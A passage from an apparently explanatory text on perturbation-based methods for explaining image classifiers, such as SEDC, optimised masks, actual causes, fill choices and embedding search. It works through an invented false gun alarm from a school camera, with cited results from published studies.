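3. If any enlarged set changes the decision, stop. If not, return to step 2 with the best set that the search hasn't yet extended, even if that set is smaller than the last one.

In the invented frame, SEDC would start from the object (0.84), pair it with each of the other regions and find the object and the hand after seven runs. On a photograph of a chihuahua, divided into 37 segments, Vermeire and Martens needed at least 73 runs to find two segments near the nose whose removal changed the answer to "French bulldog". Trying each segment alone and every pair would have taken 703 runs.

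The search can miss a smaller set. Suppose an alarm needs evidence of both a hand and a dark object. Any one of three segments is enough evidence of the hand, and either of two others is enough evidence of the object. Masking the two object segments would cancel the alarm, and so would masking all three hand segments. If masking a hand segment gives the largest single drop in the alarm score, the search may keep adding hand segments until it has all three. That set is minimal, because unmasking any one of its segments would restore the alarm, but it isn't the smallest.

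SEDC may not even return a minimal set unless the classifier is linear. Vermeire and Martens checked this on the 100 cat images by testing the subsets of each result. In 96 cases the set was minimal, and in two they found a smaller one inside it. They stopped testing the other two after 15 seconds, since a result with 23 segments has more than eight million subsets. A quicker check is to uncover one segment at a time and see whether the original decision returns, which takes 23 runs for a result of that size. This check is conclusive for a monotonic classifier, and for any other it still catches a segment that contributed nothing.

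SEDC stops when the most probable class changes, but an investigator needs to know when the score falls below the alarm threshold. A gun score could fall from 0.91 to 0.79 and cancel the alarm while "gun" remained the most probable class. The investigator should therefore change the stopping rule to f(x∖R) < t.

A variant, SEDC-T, searches for segments whose removal would change the classifier's output to a chosen class. Vermeire and Martens used it on 2,121 misclassified pictures, with the correct class as the target, and it succeeded on 86 percent of them within 15 seconds each. In one picture, the classifier had mistaken a beacon for a missile, and the search identified background clouds that resembled an exhaust plume. A similar search could show which regions kept a gun detector from reporting a phone, if "phone" is one of its classes.

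### Combinatorial testing

Some investigators may be able to run the classifier only a few dozen times. For such cases, *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, by Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, adapts BEN, a debugging tool that programmers use to find which combination of settings makes a program fail. Here the settings are the image segments, each either blacked out or visible, and a failure is a change in the classifier's answer.

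Testing many pairs of segments at once reduces the number of altered pictures needed. A picture with ten segments blacked out tests 45 pairs. The first batch of pictures is a *two-way test set*, in which every pair of segments appears at least once with both masked, with both visible, and with only one or the other masked. In one worked example with 20 segments, which form 190 pairs, 12 pictures were enough.

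Eight of those 12 pictures changed the classifier's answer. Each had several segments masked, so BEN had to compare them with the four that kept the original answer, rank the suspicious combinations and generate more pictures to distinguish between those combinations. It ended with the combination "segments 10 and 12 masked, segment 17 visible". Masking only segments 10 and 12 in the original picture changed the answer.

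This last step matters because a combination that changes the answer in a heavily damaged picture may not change it in the original. Out of 50 ImageNet pictures, the combination worked without additions for 24. For another 20, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had to add segments one at a time from an altered picture that had already changed the answer. They found no explanation for the remaining six. The method averaged about 25 runs per picture.

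The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. When it adds segments one at a time, it doesn't go back to remove earlier ones that have become unnecessary. An investigator can partly correct this with a few extra runs, uncovering each segment of the final set in turn to check whether the alarm returns.

### Optimised masks

Like LIME, all of these searches can be no more precise than the regions they start from. Another approach lets the mask take any shape and uses the network's gradients to improve it. The gradient measures how the score would respond to a slight change at each point of the mask, so the search can adjust the whole mask at once.

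Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave every pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the pixel as it was, and a value of 0 replaces it, usually with a heavy blur. Writing x_m for the resulting picture, they looked for the mask that minimises

λ Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(x_m).

The first term penalises every deleted pixel and the second is the score, so the best mask deletes a small area and lowers the score a lot. To find a small part of the picture that keeps the score high instead, they minimised λ Σ m(u) − f(x_m).

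Neither formula contains the alarm threshold. Suppose deleting 1 percent of the frame adds 0.01 to the total, and the object and hand together cover 6 percent. Deleting both lowers the score to 0.35, for a total of 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41. If deleting another 4 percent would lower the score to 0.30, the total falls to 0.40, and the search selects the larger mask even though the smaller one already turned the alarm off. The result also depends on λ, which has no obviously right value.

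The search also tended to find tricks. With a flat colour as the fill, one mask drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the picture was about. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask, averaged the score over small random shifts of it, and added a penalty for rough edges:

λ₁ Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|^β + average of f over the shifts.

The gradient ∇m(u) is large wherever the mask changes abruptly. With these modifications, the masks became smooth enough to interpret, and some were surprising. In a picture of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar. Manually masking the spoon also lowered the score more than masking the jar did.

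Fong and colleagues removed the trade-off between size and effect by fixing the area in advance. For each area a, they looked for the smooth mask that leaves exactly that fraction of the picture visible and makes the score as high as possible:

m_a = argmax f(x_m), with Σ m(u) = a × (number of pixels).

They then took the smallest area a whose mask reached a required score. If that score is the alarm threshold t, the result is a sufficient set. Finding a reversing set would instead mean deleting, for each a, the regions of that total area whose removal lowers the score most, then taking the smallest a that brings the score below t.

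By definition, no smaller mask of the permitted smoothness could reach the required score, but in practice this holds only if the search finds the best mask at every area. Gradient descent can settle on a mask that is only better than similar masks. Fong and colleagues' standard experiments also tried only six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. A result of 20 percent would mean that the search failed at 10 percent, but a mask of 12 percent might have worked. Even 5 percent is coarse for security footage. In a 640-pixel square image, it is a square patch about 143 pixels on each side, much larger than most handheld objects seen from a ceiling camera.

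The methods also need gradients, which an investigator who can only submit frames and read scores can't compute directly. Using these methods on a commercial system therefore usually requires the vendor's cooperation.

### Searching for an actual cause

Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over how to define the cause of a particular event when something else would have caused it anyway. Under the everyday test, a factor is a cause only if the event would not have happened without it, so neither the object nor the hand would count as a cause of the alarm.

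Kelly and Chockler use a definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed and Halpern later modified. A set of facts X is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing X, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of X would meet the second condition.

If an investigator can cover each region independently, the actual causes of an alarm are its minimal reversing sets. In the invented frame, the object and the hand together are the cause, and the object alone is part of a cause. Kelly and Chockler follow Halpern's convention that a part of a cause also counts as a cause, so the answer to whether the object caused the alarm can be "yes" even though the hand was also part of the cause.

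Sufficient sets need an extra check because the system might raise an alarm even on a completely grey frame. Every region would then count as sufficient, since the alarm would stay on whichever one was left visible. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) deals with such cases by requiring that some part of a sufficient cause also be part of an actual cause, so some change must reverse the outcome. An investigator can do the equivalent by running the system once on a blank frame.

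*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses minimal sufficient sets to score each part of the image. A part that belongs to a minimal sufficient set of size n gets a *sufficient responsibility* of 1/n, and a part that belongs to none gets 0. The object and the hand would each get 1. The glare and the rest of the scene would each get 0, assuming that neither is enough alone, since together they only reach 0.35. Unlike the single drops, these values show the overdetermination, because the object and the hand each have a responsibility of 1 and so were each enough alone.

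The definition requires a minimal set, but computing one exactly takes too much computation for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Kelly and Chockler use approximate algorithms, which require only the classifier's outputs and take about six seconds per image for ResNet50, a standard network. Stricter methods based on formal logic can prove that a set is sufficient whatever values the other features take. They are practical only when the classifier is monotonic or linear, so they aren't practical for classifying photographs.

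Kelly and Chockler's examples also show why the score matters, not only the class. ResNet50 classified one picture as a washbasin with a score of 0.60. A tiny part of the picture was enough to keep "washbasin" as the most probable class, but with a score of only 0.04, too low to trigger an alarm at any reasonable threshold. A larger part, both sufficient and necessary for the class, scored about 0.76, more than the whole picture. Reproducing the original 0.60 took 82 percent of the picture. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a minimum score, which for an alarm should be t.

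### Overdetermination in chest X-rays

*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the few counts of how often real images are overdetermined. Its method, CLEAR Image, explains why a classifier found pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in a chest X-ray. It replaces segments of the X-ray with the matching segments of a computer-generated healthy version, and runs the classifier on every combination of one to four replaced segments.

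In one X-ray, replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone made no difference to the probability of disease. Replacing both lowered it to 0.43, below the decision boundary of 0.5. Across 95 test X-rays, the number of segments needed to reverse the diagnosis was:

| Segments replaced | Share of X-rays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 24% |
| No reversing set of up to 4 found | 5% |

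Testing one segment at a time would have found a reversing change in about one X-ray in six.

To look for overdetermination, White and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started from the healthy version and asked whether putting back a single original segment would raise the probability of disease above 0.99. They didn't test this directly but read it from an equation fitted to the earlier runs:

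P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)),

where each s is 1 for an original segment and 0 for a healthy one. In one X-ray, w₀ was −4.9, which gives a probability of about 0.01. Restoring segment 9 added 11.7, for a total of 6.8 and a probability of 0.999. Restoring segment 11 instead also took it past 0.99. They found that 17 percent of the X-rays had two or more segments that were each enough.

LIME's linear equation can't represent this, because two segments that each supply at least 0.99 would together give at least 1.98. The curved equation can, because it levels off near 1. But it wouldn't be enough for the invented frame, where the effects don't add up even in log-odds. That takes an extra term for the combination:

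L = 2.31 − 0.66a − 0.50b − 1.78ab,

where a and b are 1 when grey covers the object and the hand. CLEAR Image lets the user include such terms.

White and colleagues also tested drawings labelled by a known rule. They labelled a drawing "diseased" if it had a square inside its large ellipse and either a triangle or a thin-lined small ellipse. For one drawing with all three features, the fitted equation correctly required the square and at least one of the other two for the diagnosis. This is encouraging, though a classifier trained on such labels could have learned a different rule.

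The 17 percent figure doesn't transfer directly to security alarms. White and colleagues removed misclassified X-rays, so they counted overdetermination in correct diagnoses, while most investigators of gun alarms will be looking at mistakes. They also counted only single segments that passed 0.99. A lower threshold, or including sufficient sets of two segments, could only have raised the count. An investigator doesn't need the fitted equation, because she can check each suspected region with one run, using the alarm threshold for both kinds of test.

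### When several sets are equally small

In White and colleagues' X-ray, masking segments 3 and 11 also reversed the classification, just as masking segments 4 and 11 did. Neither pair is a better explanation. A search that stops at its first success would report only one of them, and when SEDC finds several sets at once, it keeps only the one with the largest drop. SEDC also returns the same set every time it runs on the same picture, so a user could easily assume that no other exists. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) uses the theory of actual causes to look for more than one explanation of the same image.

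The choice of which set to report matters when people disagree about who was at fault. Suppose masking either of two pairs of regions reverses the alarm, and one pair contains a crisp packet while the other contains the skin of a student's hand. A vendor could truthfully report the first pair and leave out the second. Once a search finds one such set, the investigator should finish testing all sets of that size and list every one that reverses the alarm. If the list is long, she can state how many sets there are and which regions appear in all of them. Sets that differ only by neighbouring slices of the same sleeve probably reflect how the software divided the picture, so she can merge the slices and run the test again.

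Combining the sets into one heat map would hide whether an alarm needed both the object and the hand or would have gone off with either, because both would appear bright in each case.

The report should also state the alarm threshold, because changing it can change which explanation is correct. At a threshold of 0.80, the invented frame is overdetermined. At 0.85, with the same pixels and detector, greying out only the object cancels the alarm, and neither the object nor the hand can sustain it alone.

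## Choosing what replaces a masked region

Every run on the invented frame so far has filled the masked regions with flat grey. Masking both the held object (A) and the hand (B) stopped the alarm. The investigator now repeats that run with three other fills.

| Fill for A and B | Score | Drop in log-odds | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.35 | 2.93 | Off |
| Heavy blur | 0.62 | 1.82 | Off |
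| Black | 0.88 | 0.32 | On |
| Pixels from an empty frame of the same camera | 0.12 | 4.31 | Off |

The score of 0.88 with the black fill is poor evidence that the alarm came from somewhere other than the object and the hand, because a black patch in their outline, at the end of an arm, can itself resemble a gun. If she had started with black, she would have concluded from this score that the object and the hand are not a reversing set. She could test whether the outline kept the score high by covering the same area with a plain black rectangle and seeing whether the score falls.

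The notation x[R ← h] means the frame x with region R replaced by the fill h. The alarm stops if f(x[R ← h]) < t, so the result always depends on h as well as R. An explanation should therefore name the fill, as in "replacing the object and the hand with flat grey stops the alarm" rather than "masking the object and the hand stops the alarm".

The fill also affects the predictions of real classifiers. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often a standard classifier still named the right species. One of their fills came from an *inpainter*, a network that uses the pixels around a hole in a picture to generate content for it.

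| Fill in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur removed the least information. The average score for the correct class was still 0.32 when 2,000 pictures were blurred entirely, so an investigator who blurs a region and sees little change has learned very little about whether that region mattered. Noise gave the lowest average score, but it isn't necessarily the best fill. The bird's outline is still visible in the noise, and the score may have fallen because the noise disrupted the classifier rather than because it hid the bird.

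### Out-of-distribution inputs and missingness bias

A street scene with grey holes in it is an *out-of-distribution* input, meaning one unlike the classifier's training pictures, and training doesn't determine how the classifier responds to such inputs. The score can therefore drop after masking either because the classifier has lost evidence it was using or because it responds arbitrarily to the hole.

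In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a score of 0.83. When LIME greyed out patches of the background and left the car in view, the score fell to 0.003. Filling the same patches with inpainted scenery instead gave a score of 0.90. The grey version suggests that the classifier depended almost entirely on the background, but the inpainted version suggests that it hardly needed that background.

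In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how general this distortion is. They call it *missingness bias*, meaning that the classifier's answer comes to depend on the pattern of missing pixels instead of what remains. They compared two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, needs a value at every pixel, so they removed 16-by-16-pixel patches by blacking them out. ViT-S, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a *token*. It accepts any number of tokens, so they left out the ones for the missing patches.

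When Jain and colleagues blacked out half the patches in a picture, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture's content. ViT-S's predictions tended to stay the same, and when they did change, the new class was usually related to the original.

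They then ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed barely more than random ones would. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed ResNet-50's answer about as fast as removing patches at random. Agarwal and Nguyen found the same problem in the greyed pictures that LIME generates. The classifier labelled about 20 percent of 100,000 such pictures as jigsaw puzzle, maze or a kind of mushroom.

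Jain and colleagues' main comparison changed both the type of network and the way of removing patches, so it doesn't show that transformers are immune to the choice of fill colour. The transformer's LIME rankings agreed perfectly only because dropping a token involves no colour. Dropping tokens also means altering the program that runs the network, so an investigator who can only submit frames to a vendor's system still has to fill the masked region with something, whatever kind of network the system uses.

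Another remedy was to retrain the networks with half the patches missing. This largely fixed the problem in ResNet-50, because missing patches were no longer unusual in its training data. The drawback for an investigator is that the retrained network is not the one that raised the alarm. It would help if vendors trained their detectors this way from the start.

A gun detector with three or four classes can't output "crossword puzzle", so the bias would show up only as a gun score that is too low or too high. It should matter more when more of the frame is grey. Greying the object and the hand changes a small part of the invented frame, but the runs behind the finding of overdetermination, in which the object alone scored 0.83 and the hand alone 0.81, greyed nearly everything else. Those inputs look much less like real camera frames, and a detector might respond to any small isolated shape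 on a grey field. She should repeat both runs with the empty frame as the fill before she reports that either region was enough on its own.

### Averaging over plausible fills

Perhaps no single fill deserves to decide the answer. If a region had not contained what it did, it could have contained many things, and one can average over them:

f̄(R) = E[f(x[R ← h])], with h drawn from p(h | the rest of the frame).

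The distribution p covers what might plausibly appear in R given everything around it, and in practice a generative model supplies the samples. Chang, Creager and colleagues built this into a search called FIDO (Fill-In the Dropout region), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2019). FIDO gives each part u of the picture a probability θ(u) of staying visible. It draws patterns z from those probabilities, with z(u) = 1 for a part that stays and 0 for a part that the generator replaces, and looks for the θ that minimises

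E[L(x_z) + λ Σ (1 − z(u))].

Here x_z is the picture with its generated parts and L is the log-odds of the class. As in Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask, the λ term penalises large regions, and the search can also be reversed to look for a small region that keeps the class.

Averaging the scores of several fills can hide the one an investigator most needs to see. Suppose she generates ten fills for the object and the hand. Nine score 0.10, and one that contains a dark umbrella handle scores 0.95. The mean is 0.185, far below the threshold of 0.80, even though one of the ten plausible fills would still have raised the alarm. For a yes-or-no decision, it is better to report the share of fills that cancel the alarm, here nine out of ten, and to keep the one that didn't.

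*Knockoffs*, a technique that statisticians developed for selecting variables, put a stricter condition on the fills. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of the data, x̃, made so that swapping any set of regions between x and x̃ leaves the joint distribution of the pair unchanged:

(x, x̃) with R swapped has the same distribution as (x, x̃), for every R.

For one region, a fresh draw from p already satisfies this. But LIME, RISE and the searches for reversing sets mask many regions at once, and fills that look right individually may not fit together. With true knockoffs, every test frame would be distributed like a real frame, whichever regions were replaced.

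An identical copy of the original would also meet the condition but would be useless as a fill, so the method makes x̃ as different from x as the condition allows. In photographs, the condition may not allow much difference, because neighbouring pixels largely determine each other. A small region's knockoff may have to look much like the original, and then the score won't change even if the region mattered. The guarantee also assumes an accurate model of the distribution of camera frames, which nobody has.

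### Inpainting inside LIME and the sliding window

Agarwal and Nguyen kept existing masking methods and changed only what replaces the masked region. They used the inpainter DeepFill-v1 in the sliding window, in LIME and in MP2, which is their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask. MP2 starts with the whole image visible and masks two more cells at a time until the score falls to chance. An investigator could instead stop when the score reaches the alarm threshold, which would give her a candidate set of cells that reverses the alarm when masked.

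They scored the resulting maps on 2,000 ImageNet pictures using several measures, including the two in this table. The localisation error is the share of pictures in which a box drawn from the map misses the object. The deletion score tracks how fast the class probability falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainted |
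|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Inpainting helped every time, but only slightly. With it, the sliding window only matched the localisation error of about 39 percent that comes from drawing the box around the whole picture. For the optimised mask, rewriting the search lowered the error from 29.4 percent in Fong and Vedaldi's original to 24.4 percent, and adding the inpainter lowered it to 24.0 percent. The deletion test also replaces pixels with a flat colour, so it scores inpainted explanations using the kind of fill they were meant to avoid.

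A 53-pixel grey window placed outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while an inpainted window changed it by 0.04. The background may have contributed to both changes, but the extra 0.05 comes from the grey. If an alarm clears its threshold by 0.03, an effect of that size could make an irrelevant patch of wall look like the cause.

Inpainting also made LIME's maps more consistent across random seeds, though plain LIME was more consistent on birds and medium-sized objects.

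Filling the masked regions with DeepFill-v1 adds a modest amount of time. It takes about 0.2 seconds per image on one graphics card, so it would add 72 seconds for the 361 positions of the sliding window and a little over three minutes for LIME's 1,000 samples.

FIDO-CA, the version of FIDO that uses the same inpainter, had a localisation error of 27.9 percent, worse than MP2 with ordinary blur. Agarwal and Nguyen's explanation is that FIDO-CA searches for the smallest part of the picture to keep, so the inpainter, DeepFill-v1, has to generate a whole background around a lone object. DeepFill-v1 was not trained for this, and it added feathers and beaks to the scenery around birds. When it instead filled a bird-shaped hole from the surrounding scenery, it usually produced a believable empty background. Inpainting therefore works better for finding reversing sets than for finding sufficient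 ones.

### Diffusion edits confined to a region

Besides filling a masked region, newer generators can steer a picture towards a class the user has chosen. A *diffusion model* makes pictures by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. To steer the picture, each step also follows the classifier's gradient. The result is a counterfactual that looks like a photograph, such as the same face without the smile or the same street with a green traffic light.

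Early versions of this changed the whole picture, which made it hard to tell which change mattered. RCSB, which Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint* (2025), allows changes only inside a region fixed at the start. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, let the region move as the picture develops. Their method adds noise to the original up to step 60 of a 200-step schedule and works backwards. At each step it finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, the top 5 or 10 percent depending on the task, and widens that area slightly to form a mask M. It then sets

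next picture = M × (denoised and pushed towards the target class) + (1 − M) × (original with matching noise).

Everything outside M will therefore still return to the original. The method computes the next gradient from its current estimate of the finished picture, and a second, smaller mask limits the changes to that estimate.

Guo and colleagues compare their results with the published figures for RCSB. The flip rate is the share of pictures whose classification changed as intended. FID measures how much the edited pictures, as a group, differ statistically from real ones, so a lower score means more realistic pictures.

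| Change | Flip rate, RCSB | Flip rate, MaskDiME | FID, RCSB | FID, MaskDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (CelebA faces) | 99.8% | 100% | 2.98 | 0.71 |
| Age (CelebA faces) | 99.3% | 100% | 2.94 | 0.77 |
| Sorrel horse and zebra | 94.7% | 99.7% | 8.0 | 32.5 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 100% | 100% | 23.0 | 36.2 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 100% | 100% | 17.2 | 37.4 |

MaskDiME produced more realistic faces and RCSB more realistic animals. MaskDiME needed about a tenth of RCSB's graphics memory and ran more than 30 times faster than DiME, the older method it builds on. On street scenes from a driving dataset, MaskDiME changed the decision between driving on and slowing down every time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that FID can mislead when most of a picture is untouched, as it is here, and that noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place when there are many classes.

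A high flip rate shows only that some edit can change the classifier's answer, because the method follows the classifier's gradient and tries stronger settings until the answer changes. With the mask switched off, the smile edits still flipped the answer 100 percent of the time, but their FID rose from 0.71 to 15.94. Confining the edit to one region makes it easier to interpret but doesn't prove that the original pixels there caused the decision.

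An edited alarm frame would need careful reading for the same reason. Suppose the edit turns a crisp packet into a clearly drawn phone and the gun score falls to 0.20. The score may have fallen because the packet was the evidence for "gun", or because the new phone is evidence against it. The edit is a valid counterfactual in either case, but the investigator would still have to replace the packet with something neutral to find out what the alarm depended on. Like the optimised masks, the edit requires gradients.

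### When the fill brings its own evidence

A grey fill is crude but easy to recognise, while a generated fill is harder to check because it looks natural. In Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car photograph, a mask covered part of the car, and the inpainter used the visible part to complete it. The score was 0.83 for the original photograph, 0.84 with the inpainted fill and 0.39 with grey. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude from the inpainted run that this part of the car didn't matter, when the inpainter had put it back.

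The same could easily happen with a small object in a hand. If she masks only the object, the surrounding pixels still show fingers closed around something, and a good inpainter will generate something for them to hold. If the alarm stays on, she knows that the generated object in the same grip would also have set it off, but not what an empty hand would have scored. Masking the hand as well leaves fewer signs of a held object, but then she can't separate the effects of the hand and the object.

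An investigator can check fills with a separate object detector and by eye. For one experiment in *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) needed backgrounds with the animals removed. They generated three versions of each, used a separate object detector to pick the one with the least trace of an animal, and discarded it if the detector's confidence was still 0.20 or more. They also inspected 100 samples per editing method and revised the settings if more than 5 percent had visible faults. For an alarm, the detector used to check the fills shouldn't be the one under investigation. Otherwise, the investigator would be selecting fills for their low gun scores and then finding that the gun score had dropped.

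Another of their controls, the *sham edit*, works with any fill. It put each picture through the same editing process without removing the feature under study. An investigator can do this by filling an object-sized patch of bare wall beside the student. The score ought to stay close to 0.91. If greying the wall lowers it to 0.86, she can't put much weight on the 0.84 she got from greying the object.

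### An empty frame from the same camera

Fixed security cameras offer a fill that most photographs lack. The camera has usually recorded the same view with nobody in it, so the investigator can cut the masked region out of that frame and paste it into the alarm frame. Nothing in the patch is invented, since it shows the actual fence or pavement behind the object. This is why the 0.12 in the invented example deserves more weight than the other three scores. (The next section uses pixels from a different scene, found by searching past footage.)

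Artificial datasets can provide the ideal replacement for a masked object, which is whatever the object covered. In one of Wang and Lu's datasets, each picture consists of a car, a background and an extra object pasted in separately, so they could remove the object by restoring the pixels under it. The light matched exactly because the restored pixels came from the same background.

A real empty frame comes from another moment, so the sun may have moved, the camera may have adjusted its exposure, or a lamp may have come on. The best choice is usually the last frame before the person walked into view. She can then compare a thin ring of pixels around the mask in both frames. If the ring averages 96 in the alarm frame and 120 in the empty one, multiplying the pasted pixels by 0.8 removes most of the difference in brightness. It won't fix a change of colour or a shadow with a sharp edge. Softening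 the border of the patch by a few pixels helps avoid a visible seam, which would itself be an unusual feature.

Shadows can cause two problems. The person's shadow may fall across the wall behind the object, and the pasted patch won't include it. The object's own shadow may fall outside the mask and remain after the object is gone. If someone has named lighting as a cause of the alarm, as Omnilert did at Kenwood, pasting from the empty frame changes the object and the light together, so she can't separate their effects. She would need an empty frame in similar light, or a second run that changes the light and keeps the object. The sham edit on the wall also helps, because it shows how much of the drop comes from pasting alone.

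Filling the masked region from the empty frame also doesn't guarantee a natural picture. If fence replaces both the packet and the hand, the student's arm ends at the wrist. Few training pictures look like that, so the image is still somewhat out-of-distribution. Replacing the whole student would give an ordinary view of the school grounds, but it would test the effect of the student's presence rather than that of the packet or the hand. Replacing only the packet is more useful, because it leaves the hand in place, with the fence visible between the fingers.

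Grey, blur and the empty frame all cancel the alarm, but black doesn't, probably because of the black patch's shape and colour. She should report all four scores, say which fill she thinks is most realistic and why, and attach the filled frames. If grey and the empty frame had disagreed, she would have had to say that the answer depended on the fill.

### Removing a region inside the network

All of these fills change the picture before the network processes it. A network works in layers, each of which computes new values from the previous layer's values. Someone with access to these internal values could instead replace the ones at the object's position. The effect would depend on the layer, because values in early layers depend mostly on the pixels at the same position, while later layers mix information from across the picture.

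Wang and Lu measured this in their preprint. For each picture they made a second version without some visual cue, usually the background or an accompanying object. They ran both through the same classifier and saved the values at every layer. They then reran the original picture, replaced the values at the cue's position in one layer with those from the version without the cue, and let the remaining layers finish. Their measure for layer l is

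W(l) = (z(x) − z(l)) / (z(x) − z(x without the cue)),

where z is the logit of the original class and z(l) is its value after the replacement at layer l. Suppose the logit is 5.0 with the cue and 3.0 without it. If a replacement in an early layer gives 3.1, W is 0.95, and the replacement has undone nearly all of the cue's effect. If one in a late layer gives 4.8, W is 0.10.

A cue counts as *locked in* once W stays at or below 0.20 for at least three layers in a row. This happened for 86 to 93 percent of the cues across two datasets and two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The median point at which lock-in began was between 57 and 66 percent of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference the cue made had spread beyond its original position before W fell.

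Wang and Lu checked other explanations. Replacing values at random positions didn't produce the same pattern. Replacing a wider area delayed the lock-in but didn't remove it. Using a different replacement background moved the starting point by a median of 11 percent of the network's depth across 2,312 pairs. The evidence is still narrow because the main experiments used composite pictures of birds and cars, and most of the cues were much larger than an object in a hand. Small cues were more often locked in from the earliest layers.

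The removal described in the preprint's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, happens inside the network, after earlier layers have already processed the cue. When an investigator replaces the object in the frame itself, no layer ever receives it. The denominator of W is the effect of removing the cue from the picture. Wang and Lu also used input masking to decide which cues had an effect, keeping only those whose removal from the picture lowered the logit by at least 0.5, so their results can't show that masking the input fails.

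In one comparison, they report that removing the cue from the picture left 36 to 41 percent of its influence, while a correction they trained to act inside the network left 14 to 17 percent. They measured this remaining influence as the distance from the classifier's output on a version of the picture without the cue. Submitting that same version would leave no remaining influence, so the comparison must have used differently edited pictures. The figures therefore reflect how closely one edit reproduced another, which again depends on the choice of fill.

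The finding does matter when a vendor explains an alarm by changing values inside its own system. If the vendor blanks out the object's position in a late layer and the gun score stays at 0.90, the object may still have caused the alarm, because information about it could already have spread to other positions. The investigator should ask which layer the vendor changed, and repeat the test by masking the object in the frame itself.

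## Searching past footage for similar cases

Masking uses altered copies of a single frame. An investigator can also search past footage for unaltered frames that the classifier represents similarly, then check what they contained and whether they raised an alarm. Suppose the held object in the invented frame is a foil crisp packet. If the detector has mistaken other foil bags for guns, the packet becomes a more plausible cause of this alarm. Foil bags that raised no alarm may help show what was different this time.

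The search has four steps:

1. Choose an archive of past frames.
2. Run each one through the classifier version that raised the alarm, and save its score and its embedding (the list of numbers that one of the network's layers produces for it).
3. Measure the distance between the alarm frame's embedding and each of the others.
4. List the nearest frames that score at or above the threshold and, separately, the nearest frames that score below it.

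If φ(x) is the embedding of the alarm frame and φ(z) that of a past frame, the usual distance is

d(x, z) = √Σ (φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(z))²,

where j runs over the numbers in the list. The main alternative, cosine similarity, compares only the direction of the two lists. It treats (1, 2) and (2, 4) as identical, although they are 2.24 apart by the formula above.

The second step recomputes old scores because the logged ones may come from an earlier version of the classifier. Embeddings from two versions aren't comparable, since retraining can change what each number in an embedding represents.

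A search for similar cases can easily miss the frames that raised no alarm, because security staff mostly keep and discuss the ones that did. Leaving those frames out can make a shared feature look like the cause of an alarm when it explains very little on its own. For example, the ten nearest alarms might all show foil bags, while the archive also contains 500 equally similar foil bags that scored below the threshold.

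### What counts as similar

The layer used for the embedding affects which frames the search returns. Early layers respond mostly to colours, edges and textures at particular positions, so a search using them tends to find frames with similar layout and lighting. Later layers retain more of the information that distinguishes the classes the network learned.

In many classifiers, the last step computes the gun logit from the final embedding as w·φ(x) + b, with learned values for w and b. The logits of two frames then differ by

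w·(φ(x) − φ(z)),

which can't be larger than the length of w times d(x, z). Very close neighbours in this layer must have similar gun logits, so it is no discovery that they raised alarms too. Distant frames can also have the same logit. With w = (2, 0), the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 3) give equal logits although they are 3 apart. The embeddings (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) are only 0.5 apart, but their logits differ by 1. It is worth running the search on two or three layers and noting which cases come up each time.

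The investigator also has to decide whether to search with the whole frame or only the object. Many networks produce a whole-frame embedding by averaging over a grid of positions. On a 7 by 7 grid, an object that fills one cell contributes about 2 percent of the average, and the scene contributes the rest.

In this invented example, each embedding has only three numbers. The threshold is 0.80, as before.

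| Frame | Score | Whole-frame embedding | Distance | Object embedding | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm frame: car park, crisp packet | 0.91 | (6, 2, 1) | – | (1, 5, 4) | – |
| Same car park, phone | 0.31 | (6, 2, 2) | 1.00 | (4, 1, 3) | 5.10 |
| Same car park, folded umbrella | 0.84 | (6, 3, 2) | 1.41 | (1, 1, 1) | 5.00 |
| Corridor, foil crisp packet | 0.88 | (1, 5, 3) | 6.16 | (1, 5, 5) | 1.00 |
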